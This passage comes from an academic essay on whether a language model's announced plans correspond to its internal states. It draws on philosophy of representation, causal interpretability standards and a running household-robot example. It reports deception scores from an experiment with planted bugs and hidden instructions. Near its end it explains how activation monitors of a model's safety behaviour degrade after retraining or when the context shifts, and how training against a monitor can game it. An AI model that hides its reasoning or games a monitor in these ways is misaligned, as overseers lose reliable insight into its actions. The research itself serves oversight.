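| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

For the planted bugs, the improvement almost disappears when the directions are removed, so it seems to depend on states associated with the kind of words the model had learned to use in its reflections. The evidence from the hidden instructions is weaker. Removing the directions also made the original model more deceptive, and the trained model's deception score was still 0.25 lower than the original's when they were removed from both, compared with 0.33 lower when nothing was removed. Most of that improvement must therefore come from something else, such as a general increase in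 honesty that training on thousands of ethical reflections might produce.

The experiment shows that training a model's possible statements can change its behaviour, but not that a statement reports a plan the model already has. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training models to be consistent. They distinguish training a model's descriptions to fit its behaviour from training its behaviour to fit its descriptions. A developer could use either method to make the robot's stated plans match what it does on its errands. If the match came from training on ladder errands, more ladder errands would be a poor test of it. A better test would be to alter the model's internal state on an unfamiliar errand, such as fetching a parcel from a neighbour, and see whether the announcement and the robot's route still change together.

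## How much evidence different claims need

Few users of the household robot will run all of these tests, and some purposes don't require them all. Someone who only wants a warning before the robot goes to the shed needs less evidence than someone who relies on it to leave the key alone when the shed is open. Philosophers also disagree about what it takes for a system to have a plan. Proposed requirements include reliable behaviour, an internal state with a causal role, and a full match in structure.

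### Four views of what a plan requires

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them reliably predicts what it does. In "True Believers" (1981), he imagined Martians who can calculate every movement a stockbroker makes as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. They would miss a real pattern unless they also saw that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways. The pattern is obvious to anyone who knows he wants the shares. Dennett also wrote about a chess program that a rival designer described as thinking it should get its queen out early. The description fitted how the program played, although nothing stored in the program corresponded to it.

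Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this view interpretationism. If it is right, the robot's controller could have the ladder plan without any feature being the plan, so failing to find such a feature would not refute the announcement. But the view also does not support the claim that a particular feature *is* the plan.

The main difficulty with relying on behaviour alone is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman describes Maha, who is driving home when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, a trip she has never made from where she is. She brings the children home, but she may have used a map, tried every road until she found the school, or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead there. As Dennett could reply, more behaviour would distinguish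 these, since Maha could get around a closed road with a map but not by following the habit. But somebody has to think of closing the road, and some knowledge of the mechanism makes such tests easier to choose.

Many interpretability researchers ask whether a model uses the information in its internal states. A standard example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. At its best, it made legal moves 99.99% of the time, and probes could identify the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. A powerful enough probe might have computed the board itself, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out. But when researchers edited the activations for a square, the model's moves changed to fit the edited board.

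Showing that a feature has a causal effect on the output may be enough for anyone who wants to control a model. But it is too weak a test of whether the feature is part of a plan, because almost every state between a network's input and its output has some effect. The feature for "this text is a poem" would count as part of a plan to write "night". The philosopher William Ramsey made a similar complaint in 2017, when he wrote that cognitive science was drifting towards a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which he considered empty.

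Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon had described a stricter standard in 1990. They argued that everyday explanations assume "propositional modularity", meaning that beliefs and desires are discrete states that have meanings and cause behaviour. In one of their examples, Alice wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. It makes sense to ask which desire caused her to go there, and it may have been only the desire to send e-mail.

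The same question arises about announced plans. Suppose the robot announces that it will fetch the ladder from the shed, then goes there. The shed also contains a hedge trimmer that needs charging. The controller may represent both jobs, even though only the job of charging the trimmer caused the trip. In that case, the robot would go to the shed even if the user no longer needed the ladder.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon doubted that a common kind of neural network has such discrete states. They trained a small network to judge sixteen sentences true or false, and found the information about all of them spread across the same connections. They therefore saw no sense in asking which stored belief had produced a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people do not have beliefs as ordinarily understood.

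This standard is very demanding, and Dennett's chess program would fail it. The argument also depends on whether discrete states can be found among individual units and connections. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin, so one element of a computation can be replaceable even when no single neuron represents it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a plan's parts are discrete in this sense.

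The structural view starts from the content of the announcement. If the plan is to skip the key if the shed is open, internal states that ignore that condition do not carry out the plan. A structural match also supports predictions about untested combinations. But it does not determine what the plan is about. Goldstein and Levinstein note that different sets of things can stand in the same relations, so the equations for the ladder would also fit a plan to find a password, unlock an account and download a file. Researchers therefore also need to know what each state tracks. In addition, a flexible enough mapping can produce a match where there is no plan.

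Requiring a complete match can also be too strict. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report later research suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than one consistent procedure. Under that requirement, we would have to deny that the model represents the board, even though editing a square changes its moves appropriately.

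How much internal structure a claim must show depends on the plan. If a model's stated plan is only to end a line on "night", an internal state that forms early and fixes the ending has most of the structure required. If the stated plan is to delete files only if the tests pass, a state that causes the deletion regardless of the test results does not realise that plan, however well the model has behaved. Claiming that internal states realise a plan with several parts therefore requires a structural mapping between the two, but the mapping needs to cover only the parts the model stated. Predicting or changing the model's behaviour does not require such a mapping.

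### Harding's criteria and the possibility of error

Harding's requirement that a system use the information is one of three criteria she proposed for representation. As Yetman sets them out, a pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if it meets all three:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
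- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

The last criterion excludes states that can never be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state stands for whatever triggers it, it means "fly or bee" and is always correct. The response to a bee is a mistake only if there is a standard for what the state is supposed to detect. Millière and Buckner explain that philosophers usually derive this standard from the process that selected the state, which is evolution for a frog and training for a model.

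They also describe a test. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether a probe classifies the subject as plural at that point, and if so, they shift the activation towards "singular" and change nothing else. If the model then writes the right verb, a wrong internal state probably caused the error. Researchers could run the same test on the robot's controller after the robot arrives at a locked shed without the key. They would look for a state representing the shed as open, change it to "shut", and rerun the errand to see whether the robot fetches the key.

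Yetman's objection to tying representation to one task matters little for a whole plan but more for its parts. His map of Toronto helps explain every journey he makes in the city. By the same reasoning, a state for "shed open" that worked only on ladder errands would be a poor candidate for a representation of the shed.

Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding defends it on the grounds that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that neither explains anything alone. For example, someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will keep getting lost, and someone whose map is accurate only about highways will still do well on highways.

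He instead proposes four conditions: the state carries information about something, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that withstands small changes in circumstances, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He claims that these conditions are jointly sufficient, but not that they are necessary.

Yetman's maps show that a failed errand doesn't prove that an internal state was wrong. They are a weaker objection to the test Millière and Buckner describe, in which researchers correct the state and see whether the error disappears. Testing for misrepresentation may still be worthwhile even if a definition doesn't need to include it.

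Neither account was designed for plans. Harding's criteria concern properties of a model's input, and Yetman restricts his account to states that are supposed to fit the world. In the ladder plan, the state for $S$ is of this kind, because it is mistaken if it represents a shut shed as open. The state that sends the robot for the key is instead supposed to make the world fit it, so it is not mistaken if the robot drops the key on the way.

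### Beliefs and intentions

Like the words found by the Jacobian lens, a list of active features does not show whether a model believes something, wants it or is only reading about it. In 2025, Chalmers proposed that researchers should interpret AI systems through their propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. He calls this propositional interpretability. One of its aims is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. Part of the log for the robot's controller might read:

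- Goal: the user has the ladder.
- Belief, 90% confident: the shed is shut.
- Intention: fetch the key, then open the shed.

Chalmers speaks of "generalised" propositional attitudes, which need not share every property of human beliefs and desires. This lets researchers use the approach without first deciding whether models have minds like ours.

A log would be easier than a list of features to compare with a stated plan, because the log and the plan both consist of complete claims. But each entry needs evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for counting an internal state as a belief. The state should tend to be accurate, cohere with the model's other beliefs, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and influence what the model does. An entry for a belief about the shed would fail the third requirement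 if the method that found it didn't work for a garage. An entry for an intention needs different evidence, which must distinguish the intention from a forecast of the robot's next move.

Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have internal representations, but less sure that they have beliefs, desires and intentions. Some of the best behavioural evidence they give for these states comes from coding agents, which often write out a plan in bullet points, follow it over many steps, run tests and try something else when a step fails. An interpretationist would naturally describe the current plan as an intention. However, the user supplies the goal, each session typically starts without memory of the last, and a small change in wording can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the claim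 that models have such states.

They consider two replies. The first is that each session may be a separate agent with its own goals. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behaviour, and that the model's statements do not always match its beliefs. The first reply is enough for stated plans, because a plan for one errand need not outlast the session. The second would give users less reason to trust the plans a model states. It is also hard to test, since one could explain almost any change in behaviour as an attempt to please someone.

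Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier for representationalists, who require internal states with the right causal role, because researchers have complete access to a model's activations. Researchers with this access may still not know what the activations represent, but they can at least intervene on them.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to match types of evidence to types of claim. The ladder has three levels, which are observation, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not by itself justify a claim at the next. The paper's main example is a model that refuses harmful requests, where $h$ is an activation, $\tilde{h}$ is a value that researchers substitute for it, and $y$ is whether the model refuses.

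| Level | Question | Claim the evidence supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Does the activation help predict refusal, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activation change the refusal rate, $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* mechanism for refusal, or it works against new tricks |
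| Counterfactual | The model complied with one particular harmful request, $x_0$. Which change would have made it refuse? | In this run, that change would have caused refusal | The same change works for other requests |

Researchers can run a network with and without an intervention on the same prompt, using the same random choices, whereas a doctor cannot both give one patient a drug and withhold it. The hard part of answering a counterfactual question about a network is deciding what else to hold fixed. Suppose researchers remove the robot's "key" state and ask whether the robot would still have fetched the key. If later layers can still access the request, they may rebuild the state, and the robot fetches the key. If researchers also block that route, it may not. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Joshi and colleagues leave open when activation patching answers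 the counterfactual question people want to ask.

Evidence at the right level may also fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, researchers cannot tell from errands where the shed is shut whether the robot follows its stated condition, even if they intervene on other parts of the plan.

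Joshi and colleagues checked how often researchers overstate their results by comparing the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported, for example because a paper used "encodes" to describe a result from activation patching. This figure is rough because it depends on how strongly one reads such verbs.

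### Three claims and what would defeat them

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews the idea that models store features as directions, also distinguishes between forming a representation and using it. It notes that the hypothesis may hold for one model, layer, feature or dataset and fail for another. Anyone making one of the claims below should therefore specify which model, layer, feature and dataset it covers. The evidence listed for each claim is the minimum needed to support it.

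| Claim | Minimum evidence | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| "This signal predicts that the model will do X" | On new runs, under the conditions in which people will use it, the signal predicts X better than the base rate does | On such runs, it does no better than the base rate |
| "This feature makes the model do X" | In runs where the feature is normally active, weakening it makes X less likely and leaves other behaviour intact, while similar changes to other features do not | Random changes of the same size work as well, or the effect appears only at strengths the feature never normally reaches |
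| "This is the plan the model announced" | Swapping each step and condition has the effect the plan predicts, under a simple map that fails on an untrained copy; changing the state before the model writes changes the announcement and the action together | The model ignores an announced condition when researchers change the state for it, or the announcement and the action come apart |

The claim about prediction needs a text-only baseline only if someone claims that the activations add information beyond the text. Without the last piece of evidence for the claim about the announced plan, researchers could say only that the internal states match the announcement.

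A feature can cause a behaviour without predicting it well. In a house with a good thermostat, the boiler burns more gas on cold days while the rooms stay at 20°C, so gas use does not predict room temperature even though the boiler heats the rooms. Similarly, a feature that pushes the robot towards the ladder mostly when other features push the robot away could seem unimportant in a probe's results.

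By these standards, the activations at the line break in Qwen3-32B support a claim about prediction because they contain information about the rhyme, but patching them hardly changes which rhyme the model writes. The evidence from Gemma-3-27B comes closer to supporting a causal claim, though it is less certain that the model uses the line break in ordinary runs. No published study supports the claim that a language model's internal features realise an announced plan with several steps and a condition.

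### When a good predictor stops working

A barometer predicts storms without causing them, because a fall in air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. The prediction is good enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella, but the needle also falls in fine weather if someone carries the barometer up a mountain.

The same can happen to a tool that monitors a model's work on a company's files. Let $F$ mean that the monitored feature is active, $X$ that the model runs the tests before deleting anything, and $C$ that the request instructs it to follow a safety checklist. Suppose the checklist causes both the feature and the testing, and that the feature has no effect on the testing. Then

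$$P(X \mid F) = P(X \mid C)\,P(C \mid F) + P(X \mid \lnot C)\,P(\lnot C \mid F)$$

Suppose the model runs the tests on 98% of jobs with a checklist and 30% of jobs without one. Suppose also that 97% of the jobs on which the feature is active have a checklist. The model then runs the tests on about 96% of the jobs on which the feature is active (0.98 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.03). The figure holds on new jobs of the same kind, and the company reasonably relies on it.

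Then the company retrains the model to finish jobs faster, and the model runs the tests on only 60% of jobs with a checklist. If the feature still responds to checklists as before, the 96% falls to about 59%, even though the monitor's readings look the same.

A change of context can lower the figure similarly without any retraining. Suppose another department gives the model documents that only quote checklists, and these also activate the feature. If only half the jobs on which the feature is active contain a real instruction to follow a checklist, the figure falls to 64%.

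Yetman reports that Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using a language model's activations for six sets of statements. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate, but when the researchers negated the statements, accuracy dropped sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably learned something that accompanied truth in the original statements, such as being a simple, affirmative sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia, as Millière and Buckner suggest.

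A feature that causes the testing would be safer to monitor, because a change that affected the testing through the feature would also alter the readings. But retraining could still change how later layers respond to the feature, so researchers would need to repeat the intervention on the new model. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which components identified by ablation proved unreliable on different inputs. Causal evidence, like a correlation, covers only the conditions researchers have tested, unless there is reason to expect the mechanism to stay the same in others.

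Developers can also break a correlation by training against the monitor. If they penalise the model whenever the feature is inactive before a deletion, training could reduce the penalty by making the model run the tests or by making the feature active on every job. If the feature doesn't influence the testing, the penalty doesn't favour running the tests.

Regular checks of what the model did would soon reveal a drop from 96% to 59%, since twenty correct jobs in a row would be extremely unlikely at 59%. They would reveal much less about the promise to delete the files only if the tests pass. If the tests fail on one job in 500, a random check of twenty jobs has a 96% chance of including no test failures. To find out whether the model would keep the files when tests fail, researchers have to make the tests fail or change the internal state that represents the test result.
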